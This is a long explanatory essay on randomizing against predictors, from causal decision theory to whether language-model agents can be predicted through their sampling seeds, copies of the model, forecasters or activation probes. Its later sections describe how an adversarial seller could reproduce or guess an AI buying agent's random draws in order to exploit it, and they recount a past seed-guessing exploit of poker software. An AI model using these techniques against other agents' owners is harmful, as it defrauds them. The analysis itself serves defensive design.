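Some causal decision theorists, like Schwarz, require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to someone who knows he is going to make it. No single choice in the box sale passes this test, so a buyer who insists on a ratifiable choice has to randomize. He can also deal with the extra cent by adjusting his probabilities until the boxes look equally good. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that he would make money if he could always randomize unpredictably. They object that a decision theory should also work for agents who expect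 to be somewhat predictable, and that the seller may be able to predict the flip itself.

### Sellers who punish coin flips

The seller can't predict how a fair coin will land, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the buyer's decision to use one should be as predictable as any other decision. They consider a seller who fills neither box if she predicts that the buyer will randomize.

If the seller foresees every coin flip, the buyer who flips pays $1 for an empty box. If she foresees only some flips, and leaves just one box empty when she can't foresee the flip, his box holds $1.50 on average in those cases. He then loses money on average if she foresees more than a third of the flips, because $1.50 × (1 − 1/3) = $1, the price of a box.

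But this change alone may not be enough to exploit a causal reasoner. In the original offer he bought because he knew that at least one box was full, and now he may suspect that both are empty. If he thinks there is an even chance that she expected him to flip, and divides the rest of his belief equally between the boxes, each box has a one in four chance of holding $3. A box is then worth 75 cents to him, less than the $1 price, so he declines. He is certain to buy only if he thinks the chance that she expected a flip is less than one in three.

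Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two ways to repair the scheme. In the simpler one, the seller fills the boxes based on a prediction of which box the buyer will end up buying, then watches him while he decides and empties them if she sees him randomizing. She might see him take out a coin or, with future technology, detect the brain activity of someone silently reciting a counting rhyme. Flipping a coin now *causes* the boxes to be empty, and a causal reasoner takes that effect into account. He therefore never flips, knows that at least one box is full, and buys a box as before.

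The seller doesn't have to be good at spotting coin flips. If the buyer thinks the boxes are equally likely to be full, buying one outright is worth 50 cents to him, and so is flipping a coin to choose one if she can never catch a flip. If he thinks she would catch a flip just 1 percent of the time, flipping is worth 0.99 × $1.50 − $1 = 48.5 cents, so he prefers to buy a box outright.

False alarms don't hurt the seller much either. Suppose she wrongly empties the boxes for one in ten buyers who don't randomize, and they know this. She has to offer $2.22 instead of $2 to be sure of a sale, but she pays the prize a tenth less often, so the two effects cancel out. But she needs to empty the boxes more often for buyers who randomize than for those who don't.

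A causal decision theorist may say that nobody could observe whether a person is choosing at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that observing this is less realistic than predicting a deterministic choice.

The other repair doesn't involve watching the buyer. The seller leaves both boxes empty if she predicts a flip, but she offers a larger prize the more likely the buyer thinks it is that both are empty. If he gives this probability r, he must give at least one box a chance of (1 − r)/2 or more of being full, so he is sure to buy if the prize is more than 2/(1 − r) dollars. This threshold is $4 if r is one half and $20 if r is 0.9.

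Suppose the seller always foresees coin flips, and the buyer starts with no idea whether he will flip a coin, so he sets r to one half. She offers $4.10. He estimates that each box has a one in four chance of being full, which makes it worth about $1.03, so he decides to buy. The boxes look equally good to him, so he flips a coin to choose. She foresaw the flip and left both boxes empty, so he loses his dollar.

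This scheme requires more than the original offer. The seller has to know what the buyer believes, and the box he buys has to be empty with a probability above (1 + r)/2, which is 0.75 in this example and 0.95 if r is 0.9. The scheme also fails against a buyer who knows from the start that he will flip and knows how often she foresees flips. His r then matches her true record, so he values a flip correctly and buys only when he gains on average. The scheme works on people who judge the boxes by what they believed before they decided whether to flip, while watching the buyer works on both kinds.

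If the seller punishes randomizing, the buyer has no ratifiable option, because a buyer who knows he is about to randomize would rather not buy. A defender of ratifiability could reply that the buyer should be able to hide whether he is randomizing. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that one could equally deny that predictors like Newcomb's are possible.

### A coin for sale

If the coin costs money, CDT's advice no longer depends on how ties are broken. Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) gives an example. Death has predicted whether you will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow and will wait for you there. If you go to the other city, you live. Death is an excellent predictor, but for a small fee a merchant offers you a coin whose result Death can't foresee, though Death can foresee whether you will buy it.

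Suppose surviving is worth 10 units to you and the fee for the coin is Δ. Let x be your probability that Death is in Aleppo. Going to Aleppo is then worth 10(1 − x), and staying in Damascus is worth 10x. These add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more. The coin is worth 5 − Δ whatever x is, so CDT never recommends buying it. For the same reason, a causal reasoner in the box sale won't pay even a cent for a coin, while an evidential reasoner would pay up to 50 cents.

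In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) value a life at $1,000 and price the coin at $1. CDT values buying the coin at $499 and going to at least one of the cities at $500 or more, so it refuses the coin. Yet if Death is a perfect predictor, everyone who refuses dies, while half of those who buy the coin live. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse, and they prefer functional decision theory, under which an agent buys the coin so that Death cannot predict its choice by modeling its reasoning.

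*On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018) defends CDT by arguing that you don't need to pay for a coin. If you waver until you are exactly undecided, you may pick a city at random in your own head, which gives you the same chance of living as the merchant's coin. You could also toss the penny you were going to pay him.

This works only if Death can't foresee where your indecision ends, and Ahmed assumes that Death can. Lu doubts that this assumption makes sense. If Death relies on records of your past behavior, they won't include anything like a meeting with Death. If he simulates your reasoning, the simulation will also reach indecision and stop there. Like other defenses that rely on wavering, this one doesn't help a deterministic program, because a copy of the program will break the tie in the same way.

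Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99 percent of shots, and the kicker can use a gadget that randomizes the direction of his shot but leaves a small scar. In one, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements during the run-up, so the gadget is clearly worth using. In the other, the goalkeeper picks a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would be useless in the second case, and that Ahmed's case is like it.

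But if the goalkeeper really saves 99 percent of ordinary shots with his eyes shut, kickers who use the gadget will score about 50 times as often as kickers who don't. The intuition that the gadget is useless probably comes from doubting the goalkeeper's record. Lu accepts that causal decision theorists will do badly if Death's power is genuine and they can't randomize for free, but blames their situation. That reply is less convincing here than in Newcomb's problem. There, a causal reasoner can say that he was never offered a full box, but here the merchant offers everyone the same coin at the same price.

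In his reply, also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz distinguishes what Death can foresee about the coin from what Death can foresee about the indecision.

| Death can foresee | Causal reasoner's average | Evidential reasoner's average |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 5 | 5 − Δ |
| only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| only how the indecision ends | 0 | 5 − Δ |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The causal reasoner does better in two of the four cases and worse in one, Ahmed's. Schwarz finds no stable option in Ahmed's case, as in the box sale with a seller who foresees how the buyer's indecision will end. Someone who remains undecided is certain to die, and someone sure that he will buy the coin would rather save the fee and go straight to Aleppo. If CDT needs an extra rule for choosing among unstable options, Schwarz suggests comparing how well each would turn out for someone who had settled on it, which favors buying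 the coin.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, thinks that, ignoring the fee, it is reasonable not to care whether you use the coin. At the end of your deliberation you give yourself a 50 percent chance of surviving in either city, and the coin replaces this with an objective chance of 50 percent. The coin improves your chances if Death is waiting where you would have gone and worsens them if he isn't, and by your own estimate these are equally likely. Solomon's argument is correct given that estimate, but Death's record shows that the estimate is far too high for people who don't use the coin.

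One modified version of CDT does favor the coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a buyer might hold several sets of beliefs at once and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Suppose box 1 has a 75 percent chance of being empty under one set, and box 2 does under the other. Each box is then worth −$0.25 to him in the worst case, so he declines the adversarial offer if he has no coin. If he has one, flipping is worth 50 cents under either set, so he strictly prefers to flip and would pay up to 50 cents for the coin. He would also buy the merchant's coin. If he thinks the seller may empty both boxes when she expects a flip, the worst case for flipping is a loss, and he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This caution will also make him turn down some good bets.

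### How many random bits does an agent need?

If nobody punishes randomizing, an agent can protect itself in a single sale with one fair coin flip, which takes one random bit. An agent that faces a predictor repeatedly needs more bits. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) work out how many it needs in matching pennies, where the predictor tries to match the agent's choice of heads or tails. An agent that uses a fresh random bit in each of n rounds can't lose on average, whatever the predictor does.

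They prove that if the agent has fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits, a predictor with unlimited computing power can win an average of at least γ dollars per round. For example, suppose an agent flips a coin in each of the first two rounds, then plays heads in the third if the flips matched and tails if they didn't. A predictor who knows this rule breaks even on average in the first two rounds and always wins the third, so she averages a third of a dollar per round.

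In longer games, she lists every sequence of moves the agent's program could produce, one for each possible set of random bits. In each round she bets on the move that most of the remaining sequences make, then crosses out the ones that were wrong. If the sequences are evenly split, she gains nothing on average, but her list shrinks by half. If the split is lopsided, she will probably win. The list can shrink by half only as many times as the agent has random bits, so each round beyond that number is worth a dollar to her.

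An agent with 80 random bits for 100 rounds therefore loses at least 20 cents per round on average, the same as if the predictor guessed each move with 60 percent accuracy. It can limit its average loss to 20 cents by flipping a coin in 80 rounds and playing a fixed pattern in the other 20. A buyer of boxes with 80 bits can do better, because he is free to decline. With $3 prizes, he can flip a coin in the first 80 sales, gain $40 in total on average, and refuse the last 20. Only a buyer who can't decline an offer, such as an orthodox causal reasoner, loses money once his random bits run out.

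*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* measures an agent's randomness by its Shannon entropy, roughly the number of fair flips a random source can supply. One toss of a 0.6 coin supplies about 0.97 of a fair flip. An agent that turned 100 such tosses into 97 fair flips would lose an average of only 3 cents per round over 100 rounds. If it used the tosses directly as its moves, it would lose 20 cents per round to a predictor who knew the bias. Von Neumann's method produces an average of only 24 fair flips from 100 tosses.

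### When the predictor's time is limited

Listing every possible sequence soon becomes impractical, because an agent with 80 random bits has about 10²⁴ possible sequences and each extra bit doubles the number. Budinich and Fortnow also consider players whose computing time grows only as a fixed power of the number of rounds, such as n² or n³. Whether such a predictor can exploit an agent with few random bits depends on whether one-way functions exist.

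Suppose someone picks an n-bit input x at random and reveals only f(x). The function f is one-way if it is quick to compute and if, for every time-limited program that looks for an input with the same output, the chance of success eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of the form 1/nᵏ as n grows. Multiplying two large primes is a common candidate, because multiplication is easy and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product.

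No one has yet proved that they exist. A proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, settling one of the best-known open problems in computer science.

If one-way functions exist, an agent can use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short string of random bits, called the seed, into a long sequence that passes for random. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved in 1999 that good generators exist exactly when one-way functions do. Andrew Yao had shown in 1982 that a sequence is indistinguishable from coin flips to every time-limited program exactly when no such program can guess its next bit noticeably more than half the time. A buyer of boxes needs this unpredictability because it keeps the seller's accuracy from rising noticeably above one half.

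Budinich and Fortnow prove that, if one-way functions exist, time-limited players need only about n^δ random bits for n rounds, for any δ above zero, because they can stretch those bits with a pseudorandom generator. With δ equal to one half, that would be 1,000 bits for a million rounds, but this figure is only an illustration, since the result holds only for sufficiently long games and they don't calculate how long. If a time-limited predictor could win noticeably against the generator, anyone could test whether a sequence came from the generator or from real coins by letting the predictor play against it, and a good generator passes every such test.

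If one-way functions don't exist, this protection fails. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman describe in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* how an efficient predictor could use a learning algorithm to infer enough about an agent's secret bits from its earlier moves to predict its next move. She plays safely until the algorithm is ready, which takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to the length of the secret, and then bets on its prediction. Their proof guarantees her an advantage in only one round, so her average winnings could be tiny in a long game. They leave open whether she could efficiently win a fixed amount per round.

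Budinich and Fortnow show that, under a further unproved assumption about how hard some problems are, an agent with more computing time than its predictor can use even fewer random bits, a number proportional to log n. The number of possible seeds is then only a power of n, so a predictor with enough time could try them all. The agent therefore has to choose a seed length that gives more seeds than the predictor can search.

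An agent that cares less about later rounds needs only a limited number of random bits to keep its expected loss small, even if the game never ends and the predictor has unlimited computing power. If each round matters 1 percent less to the agent than the one before, it can flip a coin for 917 rounds and play a fixed pattern after that. Its total discounted expected loss is then less than one cent.

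### What a short secret seed can do

Suppose a program has a secret seed of 128 random bits, feeds it to a good generator, and uses one bit of the output to choose a box in each sale. A seller with unlimited computing power who knows the program but not the seed could rule out about half of the remaining seeds with each purchase she saw. After roughly 128 sales, she would probably know which box it would buy next. Over 1,000 rounds of matching pennies, she could win at least 87 cents per round on average.

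A seller with a real computer has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds to try, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second. Unless she finds a much faster method, she can predict the program's choices no better than coin flips, and with $3 prizes the program gains an average of 50 cents per sale for as long as she keeps selling.

The program is safe only while its seed is secret. Coin flips made after the predictor has filled the boxes don't have this weakness, because she can't learn the results in advance.

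## Can a software agent's random choices be reproduced?

Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which turns a seed into an internal state. Each time the program needs a number, the generator computes one from its state and then updates the state by a fixed rule. Two copies of a generator that start from the same seed therefore produce the same numbers in the same order, which is why the seed has to stay secret.

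### How a language model draws its words

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how a language model uses these numbers. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A program called the decoder then lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a number in that range from the generator, and picks the token whose stretch of the line contains that number. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the third covers the stretch from 0.3 to 0.6, so a draw of 0.45 picks it. The decoder adds that token to the text, and the model starts on the next.

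Raising the temperature makes the less likely tokens more likely to be chosen. In another of their examples, the most likely of four tokens has a probability of 0.45 at a temperature of 2, 0.64 at 1 and 0.87 at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the decoder always takes the most likely token, without a random draw.

An agent that writes out its reasoning before buying a box may make thousands of random draws while reasoning and only one to name the box. An early draw can still determine which box it buys, because each token becomes part of the input for every later one. But all the draws usually come from one seed, so longer reasoning doesn't make the choice any more secret.

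### What the seller has to match

Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model will write the same text if they start with the same weights, input and random generator state. The weights and input determine the probabilities, and the generator state determines the draw, so both copies pick the same token. Their inputs and generator states then still match, so they also pick the same next token, and so on. To repeat a buyer's draws, a seller therefore needs the buyer's model weights, input and generator state.

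| What she needs | How she might get it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, or a service that runs them | Download an open model or subscribe to the same product |
| The full input | She writes the offer, but the customer's instructions, the agent's memory and anything it looks up are harder to get |
| The temperature and other sampling settings | Guess the defaults or read the agent's code |
| The generator, its seed and the number of draws already used | Read the agent's code or logs, or guess the seed |
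| The same rounding in the arithmetic | Use the same chips and software |

If the predictor has everything except the seed, she can run a mixed-strategy simulation, which shows only the probabilities of the buyer's choices. With the seed, she can run a pure-strategy simulation, which shows the choice itself. The seed helps most when the buyer is equally likely to buy either box, because it raises her accuracy from 0.5 to 1. If he buys box 1 in 95 percent of runs, she can already predict him with 0.95 accuracy without the seed.

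A seed doesn't fix anything outside the model, so a web page or a database entry can still change, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. If the agent checks a live price while it deliberates, the seller has to predict that price too. They also note that some commercial AI services accept a seed from the user but promise only to try to repeat the output.

### Why identical requests get different answers

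Even at a temperature of zero, AI services often give different answers to the same request. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines traced most of this variation to how servers group requests (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so each customer's token probabilities change slightly with how busy the server is.

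Thinking Machines found that a language model server gives the same answers if it gets exactly the same set of requests again. Answers vary for one customer because they also depend on other customers' requests, which that customer can't see or control. Many engineers had blamed the chips, whose thousands of parallel calculations can finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this hardly matters for language models.

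To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

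The fix slows the server down. A test batch of 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the best version of the repeatable software. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach anyway.

The same kind of control also works when the decoder draws tokens at random. *CoRun* (2026) describes a test in which three models each answered 32 prompts at a temperature of 0.6 with a fixed seed, first one at a time and then in a batch of 32. Every answer had the same tokens and probabilities both times, though no answer was longer than eight tokens.

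In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) tested longer tasks, such as summarizing and writing code. Their platform lets outsiders check an AI agent's work by running it again, so each request specifies the software, the chip type, the sampling method and the seed. In 10,000 runs on two separate machines, both with Nvidia H100 chips, every result matched exactly.

No result from the H100 exactly matched the result from an older chip, the A100. But a match required identical scores behind each token as well as identical tokens, and the scores differed by only about 0.0000001. A difference that small would change a seeded draw between two equally likely tokens about once in 20 million draws. A seller with the wrong type of chip would therefore still reproduce almost every choice.

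### Why this noise is a poor coin

The differences between chips can be much larger if the software does its arithmetic with fewer digits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's answers to competition math problems typically varied in length by about 9,000 tokens from one setup to another. With 32-bit arithmetic, the lengths didn't vary.

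Such noise can lead the seller's copy of the buyer to a different box, but she can still profit if the copy is only sometimes wrong. Suppose that noise sends the copy's reasoning down a different path in 30 percent of sales, and that the copy then has an even chance of naming the right box. Her accuracy is 0.85, and she can earn up to 70 cents on average on a $1 box. The noise protects the buyer completely only if the paths always separate and he is equally likely to choose either box.

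The noise is also usually tiny. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models 50 times per setup on four types of chip and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90 percent of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percent, and about 1 percent moved by as much as 5 percent. The noise hardly affected probabilities near 0 or 1, but it mattered when two or more likely tokens had similar probabilities. An agent that strongly favors one box therefore gets almost no randomness from the noise.

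The noise can also strongly favor one outcome. If the 1,000 answers about Feynman had been purchases, with "Queens" standing for one box and "New York City" for the other, a seller who always predicted "Queens" would have been right 99.2% of the time. With $2.10 prizes, she would have made an average of about 98 cents a sale.

The buyer doesn't control the noise either, because whoever runs the server chooses how to group the requests and can install the repeatable software at any time. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to check whether a provider is running the model it advertises, by comparing its output with what a trusted copy produces from the same seed. Despite the noise, an honest provider's output matches the copy's so closely that 300 tokens are enough to tell, almost without error, whether a provider has swapped in a compressed version of the model. A seller with the seed could test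 her own copy against the buyer in the same way to learn how far to trust it.

### Guessing the seed

If the seller doesn't have the seed, she may be able to guess it. In September 1999, Gary McGraw announced in *Internet Gambling Exploit* that he and his colleagues at a software security company had found a serious flaw in online poker software distributed by ASF Software. *How we Learned to Cheat in Online Poker* (Arkin, Hill and colleagues, 1999) explains the flaw. PlanetPoker, a site where people played Texas Hold'em for real money, had published its shuffling method to show that its games were fair.

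A deck of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. The poker software took its seed from the time of day in milliseconds, so it could produce at most 86.4 million of them. By matching their clock to the server's, the researchers cut the number to about 200,000, few enough for an ordinary computer to check during a hand. A player's own two cards and the first three shared cards were then enough to identify the shuffle, which revealed every opponent's hand and the cards still to come.

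Publishing the shuffling method would have been harmless if the software had used a secret 128-bit seed.

People also tend to pick memorable seeds. The *CoRun* test and a piece of sample code from Thinking Machines both use 42, and Hydari and Iqbal use 12345 in a demonstration. That makes sense for examples that readers are meant to repeat. But if a developer copies such code into a purchasing agent and forgets to change the seed, it will be one of the first numbers a seller would try.

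If an agent chats with the seller before buying, she can also use its messages to test guesses about its seed. If she knows the model, its input and its settings, she can check which seeds would have produced those messages, as she could with past purchases. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. If each token had a 50% chance of appearing, 32 tokens would narrow these to about one.

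### Can a language model act randomly by itself?

A language model with a secret seed could still be easy to predict, because the random draws matter only if the model gives more than one option a substantial probability. Companies usually train a base model, which continues text, to follow instructions and behave as users want. West and Potts (2025) found in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* that this extra training makes models more predictable. When they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with this training strongly favored 7. When they asked for ten numbers, these versions avoided repeats, though a random list of ten usually has about three.

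The models also played rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the probability of each move and played whatever beat the most likely one. The larger base model lost 59% of the rounds that weren't ties, about the same share as the Zhejiang students lost to a program that used only their past throws. Meta's own instruction-following version of the same model lost 80%.

These models can often describe a distribution of choices without being able to sample from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied models playing survey respondents. A model asked the same question many times gives nearly the same answer each time, although it can accurately describe in a single reply how real people's answers would vary. In every family of models that they could compare, the version trained to follow instructions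 was worse at reproducing this variation than its base model.

### Foster's experiments

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested whether newer models can choose a good set of probabilities and then act on it. He used three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The models made each decision in a new conversation, with no real money at stake.

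The first task was a lopsided version of matching pennies, in which each player chooses A or B. In the version with the smallest prizes, the matcher gets $20 and the evader gets $10 if the choices match. If they don't, the amounts are reversed. Foster then raised the matcher's prize for matching on A to $40 and to $80.

The matcher should choose A half the time in all three versions, because the evader's prizes are the same in each. If he chose A more often, the evader could earn more by always choosing B. The evader should choose A less often as the matcher's prize for A rises: half the time at $20, a quarter at $40 and an eighth at $80. With any other probability, one of the matcher's options would be better than the other.

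As the matcher, each of the six models chose A in 95 to 99.7 percent of games where A could win an $80 prize, when it could reason before answering. In an earlier experiment, 96 percent of people did the same. An opponent who knows this can always choose B and earn nearly $20 a game, instead of the $15 she would average against a matcher who randomized between A and B in the right proportions.

With equal prizes, each model chose A about half the time as the matcher because Foster listed A first in half of the prompts, and the models nearly always took whichever option came first. Gemma did this in all 1,440 of its replies, and the other models did it at least 96 percent of the time. A seller of boxes writes her own offer, so she can decide which box to list first. If a buyer chose between two equally attractive boxes in the same way, she could predict him without a seed or a copy.

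Foster read 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku in the games with larger prizes. In 45 of them the model gave the correct probabilities, but in all 48 it then argued for a single option instead of choosing at random. In one reply, Gemma wrote that the ideal player would flip a coin, then went on, "But since I have to pick one," and chose A.

### Asking for exact probabilities

The second task had no opponent. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1 to 99 percent, and the other letter otherwise. Without a tool, the models' actual frequencies differed from the stated probabilities by an average of 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. When the two probabilities were unequal, the models almost always chose the likelier letter. Qwen and Gemma did so in all 3,840 of their replies, although following the instruction would have meant choosing the other letter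 about 666 times.

Reasoning before answering increased Qwen's average error from 9 points to 18, apparently because reasoning leads a model to settle on one answer. Raising the temperature made Qwen's answers more varied when it didn't reason first, but no open model came close to the stated probabilities at any temperature Foster tried.

When asked for equal probabilities, five of the six models moved close to 50 percent after seeing their earlier choices, but they did it by switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's ten-decision sequences had exactly five of each letter, which fair coin flips would produce only about a quarter of the time. Someone who had seen such a model's last choice could predict its next one at least 80 percent of the time.

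### Giving the model a random-number tool

Foster then let the models call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. For example, a model could choose a letter with a probability of one quarter by picking it whenever the number was below 0.25. In the stated-probability task, the average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size.

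The tool helped the models less in matching pennies, where nobody told them to randomize. Foster split the replies to each prompt into two halves, using one to find the opponent's best response and the other to measure how much that response would earn. The table shows the opponent's gain as a percentage of what she would earn if both sides played perfectly.

| Model | Average error in the stated-probability task, without and with the tool (points) | Games with a $40 or $80 prize in which it used the tool | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
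|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8, 2.1 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7, 2.7 | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4, 1.4 | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5, 3.0 | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6, 0.9 | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7, 1.0 | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

The third column shows the prizes from the cheapest version. Foster also ran versions with every prize 10 or 100 times as large, which made little difference, and the percentages combine all three.

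Opponents could still gain about 4 to 14 percent against four of the six models. The gains against Haiku and Luna could not be distinguished from zero. But the gain against Luna was almost the same as the gain against Qwen, and Foster had only a quarter as many replies from Luna, so he can't rule out a similar weakness in Luna.

Gemma used the tool to draw a number in 98 percent of games with equal prizes but in only 7 percent of games with a large prize. Nemotron nearly always drew a number, but it chose the wrong probabilities. As the evader in games with an $80 prize, it chose A 31 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent. It was the most exploitable of the models when they had the tool, even though it carried out stated probabilities almost perfectly.

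Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, also found that models can ignore a random choice they are given. In the game, each player has seven horses of different speeds and races one per round, and choosing at random from the remaining horses is an unbeatable strategy. The software supplied a random choice in every round. Two weaker models mostly ignored it, whatever the instructions. Stronger models tended to use it after Yang told them that random play was the best strategy, but they went back to fixed strategies against weak opponents. So even when a model has a good source of randomness, an opponent may be able to profit by guessing when the model will use it.

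Foster also compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, as if two customers had entered copies of the same model in the same game. Two copies without the tool, playing as the matcher for an $80 prize, made the same choice 90 to 99 percent of the time. With the tool, Haiku's copies made the same choice 52 percent of the time and Gemma's 98 percent. A seller who tests her own copy of the model would therefore learn almost nothing about Haiku's next choice in this game, but could predict Gemma's almost perfectly.

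### What a private coin requires

Foster's prompt called the tool's numbers "fresh", but the tool calculated them from stored seeds so that he could replay every draw. The main seeds were numbers such as 2026101701, which appears to be a date followed by 01. Using stored seeds is good practice in an experiment, where nobody is trying to cheat. But a purchasing agent with the same tool could not tell from the numbers that someone else could calculate them too.

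A private coin therefore has to start from something physical, such as electrical noise or small variations in the timing of events inside a computer. Operating systems collect this randomness and supply it to programs. The agent also needs to get its random numbers from its owner's machine, because a seller who runs the marketplace and provides the random-number tool knows the numbers before the agent does.

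The agent should make the draw only after the seller has filled the boxes, because anyone who copies its memory before then also gets any secret seed stored there. The owner can record the draw and publish the record after the sale, so it lets auditors check the decision without helping the seller.

Finally, the agent has to act on the result, which an orthodox causal reasoner has no positive reason to do. Foster suggests that owners who know the right probabilities specify them as well as supply the tool. A safer design leaves the last step to ordinary code, which draws one number and buys the matching box, so the model can't skip or repeat the draw.

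Even one extra draw can remove the protection that randomizing gives a buyer. Foster allowed up to four draws per decision, though the models rarely asked for more than one. Suppose a buyer who prefers box 1 flips a coin, keeps the result if it is box 1, and otherwise flips once more and keeps whatever comes up. He then buys box 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A seller who knows this leaves box 1 empty, and with $3 prizes the buyer loses an average of 25 cents a sale instead of gaining 50.

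## Can a language model's decision be predicted without running it in full?

A seller who doesn't know the buyer's seed can still run a copy of his model with random draws of her own. Suppose the model buys box 1 with probability p and box 2 the rest of the time. The copy and the buyer choose alike if both pick box 1, which has probability p², or both pick box 2, which has probability (1 − p)². One complete run of a copy therefore predicts his choice with probability

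p² + (1 − p)².

Suppose a model buys its usual box with probability p. A forecaster who runs the model once and predicts the same choice again is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 when p is 0.9 and 0.52 when p is 0.6. A forecaster who knows the usual box and always predicts it is right with probability p. The gap in profit is wider, because with two $1 boxes and a forecaster of accuracy α, the seller's best average profit is 2α − 1 dollars a sale. That is (2p − 1)² with the one-run forecaster and 2p − 1 with the one who knows the usual box. At p = 0.9, the seller can earn 64 cents a sale with the first and 80 cents with the second. At p = 0.6, the seller can earn 4 cents and 20 cents.

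A method that takes little compute can therefore predict the decision more accurately than one full run, as long as it identifies the usual choice. Repeating the run also improves accuracy, but only slowly when p is near 0.5. If the seller predicts the majority choice from five runs, her accuracy rises to about 0.89 when p is 0.9, but only to 0.54 when p is 0.6.

A single run doesn't show her which of these cases she is in, but a model can be trained to estimate it. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) ran two small open reasoning models ten times on each of many questions. They then trained a copy of each model to read one run, including the reasoning, and forecast how often a fresh run would give the same answer. They scored the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the questions in exactly the right order and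 0 if their order is unrelated to the right one. The forecaster trained from Qwen3.5-2B scored 0.74. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, given the same text and more than 10,000 times the computing power, scored 0.22 and 0.27.

The forecasters did much worse on types of question left out of their training. For the other model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, they scored between 0.005 and 0.24 on such a type, and further training on that type raised the score to between 0.19 and 0.54. A seller with a forecaster suited to her own offer could run one copy, see that the choice was close, and keep her boxes for another customer.

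### Reading the activations

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Anyone with the model's weights can record these activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the model will do a particular thing. Researchers fit the probe's weights to examples where they already know what the model did.

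Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether probes could predict when two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool, meaning a program such as a weather lookup. The models received users' requests from two sets of tests, When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), along with descriptions of tools. Sometimes a tool fit the request and sometimes none did.

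The researchers scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random request where the model called a tool than to a random request where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. AUROC differs from accuracy. If a model calls a tool on 95 percent of requests, a forecaster who always says "tool" has an accuracy of 0.95 but an AUROC of 0.5.

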